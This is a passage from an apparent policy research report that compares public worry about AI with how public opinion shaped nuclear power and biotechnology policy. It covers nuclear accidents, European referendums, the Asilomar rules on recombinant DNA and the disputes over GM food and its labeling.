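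The rival view is that people worry because of their experience with technology companies and AI products. In Mills' account of a panel on the midterms, Nathaniel Persily traced the public's frustration to long-standing distrust of large technology companies, especially social media platforms. He also thought executives' warnings about job losses had reinforced people's anxieties, and Axios makes a similar point. These are reasonable guesses by people who follow the subject, but neither source measures how much worry the warnings caused.

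Americans became more worried about AI between 2022 and 2023, but the timing doesn't settle whether industry leaders caused the change. ChatGPT was new, and in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Either ChatGPT or the statement could have made people more worried.

The experiments count against the strongest version of the claim that public opinion about AI is manufactured. Single messages change opinion by a few points, and in the one AI experiment that tested whether the effect lasted, it had disappeared within about two months. Many people also want regulation without sharing the campaigners' main fear of catastrophe. Engagious found that participants supported its six proposed measures whether or not they had this fear. However, no experiment has reproduced the repeated warnings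 about jobs that people hear over several years.

The evidence that experience with AI shapes opinion is also mixed. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) found that concern about AI was associated with having used a chatbot, but people who are relaxed about AI may be more willing to try one. In the University of Southern California poll, daily users were almost as likely as non-users to want more regulation. Across the seven countries in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, trust in technology companies had no clear link with support for regulation, but people who thought AI was risky supported it more.

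Researchers could get better evidence on whether worry about AI comes from people's own experience or from warnings by executives and campaigners. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment by Anelli and colleagues in which workers watched a video of an AI model doing the main task of their own occupation. The video affected their support for restricting the technology but not for traditional redistribution, so seeing what AI can do seems to matter even without a warning from a public figure. Surveys can also record how often people use AI and how often they see news about it, as the survey for *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) did. Researchers could also interview the same workers every few months at two similar call centers, only one of which had brought in chatbots. Both groups would see the same headlines. If worry rose much more at the call center with chatbots,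 experience would be the better explanation. If it rose equally at both after each round of warnings, the warnings would explain much of the increase.

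## Nuclear power: how opinion affected policy

US orders for nuclear reactors collapsed several years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, at a time when more Americans supported new reactors than opposed them. Utilities ordered none for decades after 1978. A popular explanation is that the accident frightened the public, which then stopped the industry. That would suggest one bad accident might do the same to AI, but it doesn't fit the timing. Public opposition did affect the US industry, mostly by making reactors slower and more expensive to build. In some European countries, voters rejected nuclear power directly.

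### American opinion before and after the accidents

In the mid-1970s, 61 percent of Americans favored building more nuclear plants, according to Langer Research Associates (2011). A 1976 poll in HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* found less support, with 48 percent in favor and 31 percent against.

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, with no apparent harm to anyone's health. Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* tracks responses to a Harris poll question about building more nuclear plants. Supporters led opponents by 26 points before the accident and by 1 point just after it. Their lead recovered to 19 points by August but disappeared in two polls that fall, around the time an official commission reported on the accident. By January 1980, supporters led by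 12 points.

Opposition was already growing before the Three Mile Island accident. In October 1978, 56 percent of Americans opposed a nuclear plant in their own community and 35 percent favored one. Another survey using the same question shortly after the accident produced almost the same results. In *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe*, Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues (2018) cite Rosa and Dunlap's 1994 review of three decades of polls and conclude that the accident reinforced a decline in public support that had begun in the mid-1970s.

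In April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread radioactive fallout across much of Europe. The next month, 19 percent of Americans favored building more nuclear plants, according to Langer Research Associates. Rosa argues in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* that Chernobyl turned the public's ambivalence into lasting opposition. In March 1999, 60 percent opposed building more plants and 26 percent were in favor.

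People can oppose new reactors and still want to keep the old ones. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* (2025) reports that 57 percent favored using nuclear energy in 1994. Wording also affected the answers. Resources for the Future compared 12 questions that mentioned safety when asking about new plants and found that opposition varied by 40 points, depending on how much assurance the question gave.

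### Did public fear end American construction?

The table uses figures from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*.

| Period | Reactors ordered | Orders canceled |
|---|---|---|
| 1972–1973 | 80 | 7 |
| 1974–1978 | 41 | 46 |
| 1979–1985 | 0 | 62 |
| 1986–2003 | 0 | 9 |

Reactor orders fell from 42 in 1973 to 4 in 1975, and utilities eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. By the end of September 1974 they had postponed 70 reactors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. Public fear can't explain this, because most polls still showed more support than opposition.

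The economy explains nuclear power's decline better than public opinion does. According to GAO, Congress's audit agency, inflation and interest rates soared after the 1973 oil embargo, and forecasts of electricity demand fell sharply. Utilities had planned for demand to grow by about 7 percent a year, which would double it in 10 years. At 3 percent a year, demand takes 23 years to double, so a utility that had ordered several reactors might need only one.

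The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) examined the first 100 cancellations and the reasons utilities gave for them. For many reactors, utilities gave more than one reason.

| Reason | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of demand | About half |
| Trouble raising money | 44 |
| Changing or uncertain regulation | 37 |
| Other power sources had become cheaper | 18 |
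| State refused permission | 6 |

Utilities never gave regulation as the only reason for canceling a reactor. Public opposition isn't on the list of reasons, although political opposition contributed to the states' refusals. Utilities may have preferred some explanations to others, but the agency checked them against industry-wide data and found that demand forecasts had fallen and money was short. Opponents also had some early successes. Power Magazine reports that Georgia Power cited citizen opposition and regulatory changes when it canceled two reactors in 1974, though critics blamed the company's management.

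Slower growth in demand should have hurt coal plants too. Utilities did cancel 39 fossil-fuel units between 1972 and 1982, but these had only about a fifth of the capacity of the canceled reactors. Reactors took longer to build and cost more up front, so a utility short of money had more reason to drop them. Public opposition may also account for some of the difference.

The accident at Three Mile Island still mattered. For 10 months regulators issued no operating licenses, and they wrote new safety rules. More than half of all reactor cancellations came in 1979 or later. But 51 reactors received full-power licenses from 1980 on, and the number of operable reactors rose from 69 at the end of 1979 to 112 in 1990.

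The accident may also have prevented a recovery. Orders were already near zero, so they could hardly fall further, and we can't tell how many utilities would have returned to nuclear power if the accident hadn't happened. In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, called nuclear power "an option that no electric utility would seriously consider."

Public support for nuclear energy recovered without a matching revival in construction, which suggests that public opinion was not the main obstacle. Gallup recorded 62 percent support in 2010. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) recount in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* that two South Carolina utilities abandoned a pair of unfinished reactors in 2017 because of delays and cost overruns. Two reactors in Georgia opened in 2023 and 2024, years late and at more than twice their original estimate of $14 billion.

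### How opposition raised costs

Opponents of nuclear power could delay reactors without majority support. In 1971, when most Americans supported nuclear power, a federal court ruled for a small group of campaigners in Maryland and ordered regulators to review the environmental effects of reactors more thoroughly. Licensing slowed across the country while regulators rewrote their procedures.

Delay is expensive because a utility pays interest on a plant that earns nothing. If it has borrowed an amount D at an annual interest rate r, and a lawsuit delays the opening by t years, then

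Extra interest = D × ((1 + r)^t − 1)

A three-year delay on a plant with $1 billion of debt adds about $160 million in interest at a rate of 5 percent and about $330 million at 10 percent. A lawsuit that caused the same delay therefore added about twice as much interest when rates were high. This makes it hard to say how much of the cost came from opponents and how much from the economy.

Safety rules gave opponents another way to fight new plants. After Three Mile Island, regulators required an approved evacuation plan before a new plant could operate. Officials in Suffolk County, New York, refused to take part in a plan for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, arguing that residents couldn't get out in time. The plant, which had cost more than $5 billion, got its full-power license in April 1989 but shut down two months later and never restarted.

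Construction costs provide some evidence of how much opposition mattered. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that American states with more pro-environmental politics had higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants. High local wages are an unlikely explanation, because they would probably have raised the cost of both. Environmental campaigners were fighting nuclear power much harder than coal at the time, so the result is consistent with opposition raising costs. But these states might also have differed in other ways that affect only reactors, and the paper describes its evidence as suggestive.

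Cost studies also can't easily show whether a safety rule came from public fear or from engineers. The Energy Information Administration noted that running the early reactors had revealed many unforeseen safety problems. Fixing them would have cost money even if nobody had protested. In France, where protesters had little influence over licensing, costs also rose, but by much less than in the United States.

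Coal and oil companies also stood to gain from opposition to nuclear power. Makarin and colleagues studied votes in Congress from 1979 to 2014 and found that, after Chernobyl, a given member was more likely to vote against nuclear power when receiving more money from fossil fuel companies. The link was strongest for close votes and did not exist before the accident. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to give anti-nuclear speeches. Public fear may have made lobbying more effective, but companies might also have given more to politicians who were already changing their minds.

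Makarin and colleagues also show that the number of operating reactors grew more slowly after Chernobyl, especially in democracies. This is weaker evidence, because reactors take many years to build. Growth slowed in the United States partly because utilities had stopped ordering reactors in the 1970s, and the number of operable reactors there rose by 11 between the end of 1986 and 1990.

### Referendums in Austria, Sweden and Italy

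Austria rejected nuclear power before the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. In a November 1978 referendum, 50.5 percent of voters, a margin of about 30,000 votes, opposed opening the country's first nuclear plant, which was already complete. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave nuclear supporters who disliked him a reason to vote no. He stayed in office, parliament banned nuclear power, and his party won a larger majority the next year.

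Sweden's politicians agreed to a referendum soon after the Three Mile Island accident. The parties chose the three options on the March 1980 ballot, and all of them eventually ended nuclear power, so voters could not choose to keep it permanently. Two options let the country finish and use 12 reactors, and together they received 58 percent of the vote. The third, closing all reactors within 10 years, received 39 percent. Parliament then set 2010 as the end date, but Sweden still has six reactors running.

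Chernobyl then increased support for Swedish opponents of nuclear power. In *The Electoral Consequences of Nuclear Fallout*, Mehic (2020) compared municipalities that received different amounts of fallout. Those with more fallout gave more votes to the anti-nuclear Green Party, which entered parliament in 1988, even after he accounted for earlier views on nuclear power. Wind and rain determined where the fallout landed, so this is unusually good evidence that the accident changed how people voted.

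In November 1987, a year and a half after Chernobyl, Italians voted on three referendum questions about nuclear power. The questions concerned details, such as whether the national government could choose a site over local objections, and none asked whether to close the existing plants. But more than 70 percent voted against the industry on each question, and politicians treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power as a whole. The government had shut down all of the country's reactors by 1990.

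### Why protest worked in some countries

Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) compares anti-nuclear movements in four democracies. It argues that a movement's success depends on political institutions as well as on how many people support it. Institutions affect how easily outsiders can influence decisions, for example through parties, a strong legislature or public hearings. They also affect how well the government can carry out its policies, which depends on its control over courts, regional governments and utilities.

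| Country | Access for opponents | Government's power to carry out policy | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Open | Strong | Parties took up the issue and held a referendum |
| United States | Open | Weak | Opponents used hearings and lawsuits, which caused delays |
| West Germany | Closed | Weak | Mass protests and court cases led to a stalemate |
| France | Closed | Strong | The program continued almost unchanged |

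France decided on a large nuclear program in 1974, after the oil embargo, without a vote in parliament. A state-owned utility built the reactors with government backing, so it didn't face the financial troubles of private American utilities. Police broke up a huge protest at Creys-Malville in 1977, and one protester died. François Mitterrand promised to restrain the program before he became president in 1981. In office, he canceled one bitterly disputed plant in Brittany and let most of the rest go ahead.

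Institutions are only part of the explanation. France had little oil or gas of its own, and its main parties largely agreed on nuclear power. Bauer and colleagues cite research showing that support in France rose after Three Mile Island, so the government may have had less opposition to resist. With only four countries, we can't separate these causes. In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb examined 18 countries in the period before Chernobyl and found that public opinion and conflict among elites also affected what movements achieved.

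### After Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami disabled the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (Latré, Perko and Thijssen, 2017) analyzed a survey of 23,331 people in 41 other countries and found that support for nuclear power fell from 51 to 46.5 percent. But the survey took place after the accident, so people had to recall their earlier view, and it asked about the disaster first, which could have exaggerated the change. Ipsos' *Sharp World Wide Drop in Support for Nuclear Energy* reported a much larger drop, from 54 to 38 percent.

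Bauer and colleagues instead used polls from before and after each accident. In the typical country with data, acceptance of nuclear power fell about twice as much after Chernobyl as after Fukushima, and about three times as much as after Three Mile Island. Countries that reacted strongly to Chernobyl also tended to react strongly to Fukushima (a correlation of 0.84), though only 11 countries had data on both.

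Few governments changed course after the Fukushima accident. A year later, the World Energy Council's *World energy perspective* (2012) found that Germany, Switzerland and Italy were the only European countries whose nuclear policies had changed. In China, support had fallen from 84 to 70 percent, which was still high, and the government soon resumed building reactors.

Germany's reversal was the sharpest. In 2000, a government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed to phase out nuclear power, but Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010. Within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Merkel suspended the extension and ordered the oldest reactors to shut down. The Greens still won control of Baden-Württemberg, a conservative stronghold, less than two weeks later. In June, parliament voted by a huge majority to close every reactor by the end of 2022.

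Merkel could act quickly because Germany already had a phase-out plan and a strong anti-nuclear party, and elections were coming up. GlobeScan's *Opposition to Nuclear Energy Grows* (2011) found that 52 percent of Germans backed the shutdown policy, a smaller majority than in the parliamentary vote. Opinion later turned against the phase-out, but the government kept the last three reactors running for only a few extra months during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. When they closed in April 2023, a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 59 percent of Germans thought it was the wrong decision.

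Italy held another referendum in June 2011, and 94 percent voted against a plan for new reactors. About 55 percent of eligible voters took part, enough to make the result binding. The ballot also covered water privatization and a law that protected Prime Minister Silvio Berlusconi from trial, and many people may have turned out to vote on those issues.

### The recovery of support

Opinion began to recover fairly soon after Fukushima. A later Ipsos poll found that support had risen in 21 of 24 countries, but not in Japan, Poland or Spain (NS Energy). American support later fell again, and in 2016 Gallup found a majority opposed to nuclear energy for the only time since it began asking in 1994. By March 2025, 61 percent of Americans were in favor.

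*2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2026) found even higher support, with 77 percent in favor. The report includes advice on how to make people more favorable, so its sponsor isn't neutral, and its results leave out people with no opinion. The results also suggest that many people's views are weak. Only 35 percent felt strongly either way, and in the previous year's survey, a single graph about nuclear power's reliability raised strong support from 29 to 44 percent.

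In Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026), 53 percent of Americans still opposed a nuclear plant in their area, down from 63 percent in 2001. More of them, 71 percent, opposed a local AI data center in the same survey (Gioino, 2026).

Governments have changed policy too. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025, Sweden approved financial support for new reactors, and Italy's cabinet backed a bill to allow them despite both referendums. In the United States, President Trump ordered regulators to speed up licensing and set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. Taiwan, however, closed its last reactor in May 2025. Three months later, 74 percent of voters in a referendum supported restarting it, but turnout was too low for the result to count.

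It's hard to say whether opinion led policy or followed it. In Europe, concern about energy security probably influenced both, since Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised gas prices and worried voters and ministers at the same time. In the United States, Bisconti found that people who see energy as a very serious problem are about twice as likely as others to strongly favor nuclear power. But American support for nuclear power was rising while worry about energy fell. According to Gallup, the share of Americans who worried a great deal about the supply and cost of energy dropped from 47 percent in 2022 to 35 percent in 2025.

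Concern about climate change doesn't fully explain the American recovery either. Between 2023 and 2025, support rose mostly among Republicans and independents, who generally worry less about the climate than Democrats. Over a longer period, the share of Democrats who wanted more emphasis on nuclear power did rise, by 10 points between 2021 and 2026, to 42 percent.

Technology companies need power for AI, and some have made deals to get it from nuclear plants. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of electricity from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had closed in 2019 because it was losing money. Google, Amazon and Meta have also made nuclear deals. Public support makes these plans easier, but there is little sign that it caused them.

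### What AI shares with nuclear power

Experts have been more confident than the public about both nuclear power and AI. In 1983, Cohen and Lichter noted in *Nuclear Power* that most scientific experts still strongly supported nuclear energy as public opposition grew. Governments have also promoted both technologies as matters of national strength, and many people's opinions about them are weak enough that an event could change them.

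However, much of the opposition to nuclear power relied on features of reactors that AI models lack. A reactor has a fixed site, with neighbors who can organize. It also needs a license, so opponents know which agency to sue and when. Data centers share both features, but people in every state can start using a new AI model on the day of its release. A half-built reactor also earns nothing, while an AI developer can keep selling an older model as it waits to release a new one.

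Nuclear accidents are easy to recognize. Instruments in Sweden detected Chernobyl's fallout before the Soviet government admitted the accident. Some AI failures might be just as obvious, such as an attack that shut down a power grid. But if hiring software wrongly rejects thousands of people, each may get only an email and never learn that AI was involved.

The economic conditions also differ. American opponents of nuclear power faced utilities that had ordered more reactors than they needed and were struggling to pay for them. Demand for AI companies' products is growing fast, and the companies have raised enormous sums. Opposition to AI might accomplish much more if demand slowed or financing became expensive, since even a short delay could then lead a company to give up a project.

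## Biotechnology: how opinion affected policy

American biologists wrote the first safety rules for genetic engineering themselves, and Congress never replaced them with a law. Two decades later, shoppers and campaigners in Europe drove genetically modified (GM) food out of most supermarkets there, while Americans kept eating it, usually without knowing. The public had far more influence in some of these disputes than in others, although the technology was much the same.

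### The pause and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what is called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to splice genes from a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters and put them into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. After a colleague phoned in 1971 to object, Berg postponed putting the genes into *E. coli*.

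*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how worry about recombinant DNA spread among biologists. In July 1974, a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiments. One kind could give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to other DNA. Some scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all of them observed the pause.

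About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center in California, to decide how to resume the experiments. Berg chose the guests. Sixteen journalists could attend if they published nothing until the meeting ended. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter demanding public participation, but the conference never formally discussed it. On the third evening, lawyers warned the scientists about negligence suits and suggested that the secretary of labor might gain authority over their laboratories. Fredrickson recounts that this made the scientists more determined to reach their own agreement. The next day, all but four or five voted for rules that required stricter containment for more hazardous experiments. A day later, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, adopted them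 as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

At this stage, scientists controlled the agenda almost completely. They treated recombinant DNA as a question of laboratory safety and set aside biological weapons and the alteration of human genes. *Germ Line Gene Editing* recounts Senator Ted Kennedy's complaint that the scientists were making public policy in private. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH during the disputes that followed, is more sympathetic to them.

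### The Cambridge hearings

Newspapers that had paid little attention to recombinant DNA ran scare headlines after Asilomar, according to Time's *Doomsday*. In June 1976, an article about a laboratory Harvard planned to build reached Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, who enjoyed picking fights with the university. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that Vellucci turned a question of research policy into one of public health, over which the city had broad legal powers. Vellucci asked why anyone would do such work in one of the country's most crowded cities, and what would go down the sewers.

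Residents packed City Hall for a hearing on June 23, the day the NIH issued its full guidelines. The city council then imposed a three-month moratorium and later extended it by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. It also appointed a review board of local citizens, including clerical workers, physicians and neighborhood leaders. After months of study, the board recommended letting the research resume with extra precautions. The council's 1977 ordinance required laboratories to follow the NIH guidelines, banned experiments that needed the highest level of containment, and set up a city committee to oversee the remaining research.

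Time judged the ordinance only slightly stricter than the NIH guidelines. Although the public had gained a say in who made the decision, the result was close to what scientists had already chosen. Board members may have found the scientists' case convincing. They also considered only safety, describing the "philosophical issues" as beyond their charge.

Because of the delay, Harvard biologists had to borrow laboratory space at MIT or as far away as New York. The chemist Walter Gilbert did important gene-cloning experiments at a British biological warfare laboratory to avoid waiting.

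### The federal bills and the companies

Researchers at first wanted a federal law because other cities were also considering their own rules. Many urged Congress to set uniform national guidelines, Fields reports in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*. But Kennedy's bill would have created an 11-member commission with six non-biologists. The commission could have licensed laboratories, sent inspectors and fined violators up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*.

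Many scientists then turned against legislation. According to Sullivan's *Legislative the Laboratories*, new findings had by then persuaded some of those who first raised the alarm that the research was safe. Scientists also feared that Congress would let cities impose stricter limits. Harvard lobbied for a clause overriding local rules and withdrew its support from a House bill after an amendment weakened the language on federal standards (The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*). None of the bills passed, and the NIH began to relax its guidelines substantially at the end of 1978.

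The scientists' rules probably made a law seem less necessary, as the self-regulation model would predict. Most of the bills would have extended the NIH guidelines to private laboratories rather than replaced them. But the pause had also given the public a reason to be afraid, a drawback that the model leaves out. Without Berg's letter, the bills might never have been introduced. They also failed only after new evidence and heavy lobbying, so we can't tell whether self-regulation would have stopped them on its own.

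Local laws continued to spread even without a federal one. Companies could have avoided them by moving, and Genentech chose industrial South San Francisco partly because it feared demands for regulation elsewhere. Biogen, however, picked Cambridge in 1980 to be near Harvard and MIT. An executive also noted that the battle there had already been fought, while neighboring cities were unpredictable. Another company, the Genetics Institute, gave up a site in nearby Somerville after some 200 residents showed up to question its plans. It then faced protests in Boston and moved to Cambridge in 1982.

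Biogen accepted inspections and fees but objected to an annual permit review, which could have closed its plant after the company had spent millions of dollars. Vellucci had also come to want the jobs and taxes. He privately told the Genetics Institute's chief executive that he would "roast" him at the public hearing but wanted the company in Cambridge.

By 2024, 90 communities in Greater Boston had their own rules, and the area had the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. Scheffler argues that the rules helped by giving investors certainty. The universities may have mattered more, and California's industry grew quickly under looser rules. But strict local regulation evidently didn't drive the Boston industry away.

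### Why Europe and the United States split over GM food

GM crops reached the market in the mid-1990s. Most were soybeans and corn that tolerated weedkiller or resisted insects, which could save farmers money but offered shoppers no obvious benefit.

One explanation for the different policies is that Europeans disliked GM food more. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* (Vogel, 2001) cites two sets of surveys, and the table shows how many people in each saw a serious danger.

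| Country | Genetic engineering is a serious health hazard (1995) | Genetic modification is a serious risk in food (late 1990s) |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 85% | 65% |
| Austria | 60% | 69% |
| Germany | 57% | 50% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 39% |
| United States | 21% | 14% |

Europeans were still wary of GM food in 2010. In that year's EU Eurobarometer survey, 61 percent disagreed that governments and companies should encourage it, and 23 percent agreed.

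Vogel attributes much of the hostility toward GM food to mad cow disease. For years the British government had insisted that beef from infected herds was safe. In March 1996 it announced that ten people had developed a fatal brain disease, probably from exposure to the cattle disease. American GM soybeans began arriving later that year, unlabeled and mixed with ordinary ones. The share of Britons strongly opposed to GM food rose from 29 to 40 percent between 1996 and 1998.

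But the table shows that Europeans were already much more worried than Americans in 1995, before the mad cow crisis. The crisis probably did more to draw attention to food safety and destroy trust in official reassurance than to create the dislike. Campaign groups then had a receptive audience, and AICGS (2013), a research institute on German-American relations, credits them with shaping European opinion. The American seed company Monsanto also tried to shape it, with a $1.6 million advertising campaign in Britain and France in 1998. During the campaign, the share of British consumers with negative views rose from 44 to 51 percent.

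The other explanation is institutional. A 1990 European law treated GM crops as a separate category, required an environmental risk assessment, and let each national government object to a product. In the United States, a White House working group that met out of public view decided that existing laws were sufficient and that regulators should judge a crop by its properties, not by how it was made. European opponents therefore had a special approval process to block and 15 governments they could try to persuade, while American opponents had no such process.

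The timing helps test these explanations. The EU approved several GM crops under its 1990 law before changing course. Tiberghien and Papic date the change to 1997–1999, amid campaigning and high public concern. The basic law was the same before and after, so it can't explain the reversal by itself. Disapproval alone wasn't enough to change policy either. In a January 1999 Time poll, 81 percent of Americans wanted mandatory labels on GM food, but the federal government did not require them. Few Americans were paying attention, and that August only a third knew that supermarkets sold GM food.

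Trade protection is a weaker explanation. Vogel points out that Europe grew few soybeans, that import limits could raise its farmers' feed costs, and that European biotechnology companies wanted looser rules. AICGS describes European farm groups as opponents of GM crops. But France's main farmers' union supported GM corn in 1996, so farmers may have changed sides after shoppers did.

*Responsiveness to Different National Interests* (Mühlböck and Tosun, 2018) studied every GM authorization on which EU ministers voted from 2004 to 2014. Public opinion at home influenced the ministers' votes, but so did party politics and the interests of particular industries.

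### Supermarkets and the moratorium

Supermarkets acted before most governments did. In 1998 Iceland, a British frozen-food chain whose head was a Greenpeace member, said it would stop using GM soy in its own products. Sainsbury's and other chains followed, and British retailers then agreed on a joint standard for buying GM-free food.

Shoppers had earlier been willing to buy some GM food. From 1996, two British chains sold about 1.8 million cans of tomato purée that was clearly labelled as GM and cheaper than the ordinary kind. But a supermarket can have reason to change suppliers even if most of its customers don't object. For example, if GM soy cut a chain's costs by 1 percent but 5 percent of its customers would shop elsewhere to avoid it, the chain would have good reason to drop the soy.

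The EU approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004. In June 1999, five governments said they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labeling and tracing GM products. The EU's weighted voting allowed a minority of governments to do this. By about 2000, the EU had licensed nine GM crops, while the US Department of Agriculture had approved 50. The American share of Europe's corn imports fell from 86 percent in 1995 to 12 percent in 1999.

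The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization about the EU's moratorium in 2003. In 2006, a panel ruled that the moratorium had caused "undue delay" and that bans in six countries lacked proper risk assessments. It didn't decide whether GM food was safe. The EU had already resumed approvals, with mandatory labels, but supermarkets still had little reason to stock the products.

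Since then, European governments have often failed to reach the required majority for or against a GM crop, and the European Commission has then approved its import. European farm animals eat large amounts of GM soy, and the law doesn't require a label on the resulting meat, milk or eggs. Europeans who dislike GM food have therefore had much more influence over what they can see on the shelf than over what goes into animal feed, as Culpepper's theory of quiet politics would predict.

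### Labels in the United States

American disputes over labeling genetically modified (GM) food are a more direct test of whether the public or organized interests have more influence, because most people favored labels and most large food companies opposed them. Food Safety News' *Big Setback for Right to Know About GM Foods* (2012) cites a March 2012 poll in which nine out of ten Americans supported labeling.

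This support was broad but shallow. In a 2013 Rutgers University survey, only 7 percent of Americans mentioned genetic modification when asked what was missing from food labels, but when asked directly, 73 percent said that labels should disclose it. In a 2015 Oklahoma State University survey, 80 percent also supported mandatory labels on food containing DNA, although nearly all food contains it.

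California's Proposition 37, on the ballot in November 2012, would have required labels on most GM food. It began with more than two-to-one support. Opponents raised $45.6 million, including $8.1 million from Monsanto, while supporters raised $8.9 million. The Los Angeles Times' *California's Prop. 37 food labeling initiative trailing badly* describes a steady fall in the polls during heavy negative television advertising. The measure lost by 51.4 to 48.6 percent (*Genetically Engineered Foods. Labeling* (2012)).

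An organizer for Proposition 37 told WGBH, in *California Rejects Labeling of Genetically Modified Food* (2012), that the campaign couldn't afford enough airtime. Food Safety News' *Why Did Proposition 37 Fail?* (2012) disputes that spending alone explains the loss. The measure had some odd exemptions that its supporters had trouble defending. Early support for ballot measures also often shrinks once voters hear the objections, so some of the drop in support would probably have happened anyway. Spending could still have decided the result by causing only part of the drop, because the measure would have passed if 1.4 percent of voters had switched from no to yes.

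Similar measures failed narrowly in Washington in 2013 and in Oregon in 2014, where the margin was 837 votes. Opponents greatly outspent supporters in both states. Colorado's voters rejected labels by about two to one, so advertising is a less obvious explanation for the defeat there.

Vermont's legislature passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on genetically modified food. The state has no citizen initiative, so food companies couldn't defeat the law with an advertising campaign before a popular vote. They sued instead, but a judge refused to suspend the law, and it took effect on July 1, 2016. By then, several large companies had begun labeling their products nationwide because separate packaging for one small state would have been expensive.

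Congress preempted Vermont's law within a month. A Senate bill to replace state requirements with voluntary labels had failed in March, but a compromise passed the Senate 63–30 and the House 306–117. President Obama signed it on July 29. The new law requires disclosure but lets companies use a code that shoppers have to scan. In a study for the government, 85 percent of participants had technical trouble with such codes. The later regulations also exempted many refined sugars and oils.

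The government adopted the mandatory labeling that nine in ten people wanted, but food companies also got much of what they wanted, including a single national rule. A study that recorded only whether the government adopted labeling would count this as a win for the public and miss what the companies gained. The companies got preemption of state laws only after accepting a federal requirement, whereas the proposed bans on state AI laws included no federal requirement in exchange.

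### Effects on research and investment

European policy discouraged research on GM crops. Applications for field trials in the EU fell by about three-quarters in the few years after 1998, while American approvals of field trials reached 1,194 in 2002. In a European Commission survey published in 2003, about six in ten responding companies had canceled GM projects in the previous four years, often because of uncertainty about the law or the market. In 2012 the German company BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina, saying that many European consumers, farmers and politicians did not accept the technology.

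These figures don't show how much of the loss came from the law and how much from consumers. A company has little reason to test a crop that supermarkets won't buy, even if regulators would approve it. European companies could also keep investing elsewhere, as Bayer, another German company, did when it bought Monsanto in 2018.

Europeans showed much less resistance to medicines made with recombinant DNA, such as insulin, than to genetically modified crops. Patients could see how these medicines helped them, while shoppers saw no benefit from a soybean that tolerated weedkiller.

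### Europe's new rules on gene editing

In 2018 the EU's top court ruled that plants altered with newer gene-editing techniques fell under the existing GM law. On June 17, 2026, the EU adopted separate rules for these plants, which will apply from 2028. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) describes the two categories. Plants with limited changes that could have come from conventional breeding will follow a simplified procedure, while more heavily altered plants will stay under the GM rules. At Parliament's request, plants that tolerate weedkiller or produce insecticide can't qualify for the simplified procedure.

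A coalition of 30 European farming and food organizations welcomed the regulation, according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026). Critics quoted in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) said Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. Seeds in the easier category will need a label, but food made from the plants will not. In a 2021 Ipsos poll for the Greens in the European Parliament, however, 68 percent of Europeans who had heard of the new techniques wanted such food labeled.

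Opponents seem to have had less public attention to help their cause than in the 1990s. In 2019, only 27 percent of Europeans chose GM ingredients as one of their main food concerns, compared with 66 percent who said they were worried about them in 2010. The two surveys asked different questions, which may explain part of the drop. Lawmakers excluded weedkiller-tolerant plants, which suggests that they still took account of the older objections.

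### Can people refuse AI as they refused GM food?

As with recombinant DNA, some of the scientists who developed AI were among the first to warn about it, and companies now fear a patchwork of local rules. Distrust of social media companies may also affect how people see AI, much as mad cow disease affected how Europeans saw GM food.

But the 1974 pause was unusually easy to arrange. Few laboratories could do the experiments, nobody was yet selling the results, and the NIH could withhold grants from scientists who broke its rules. AI companies have private funding and products that earn money. A long pause would cost them much more, and no single funder could enforce it.

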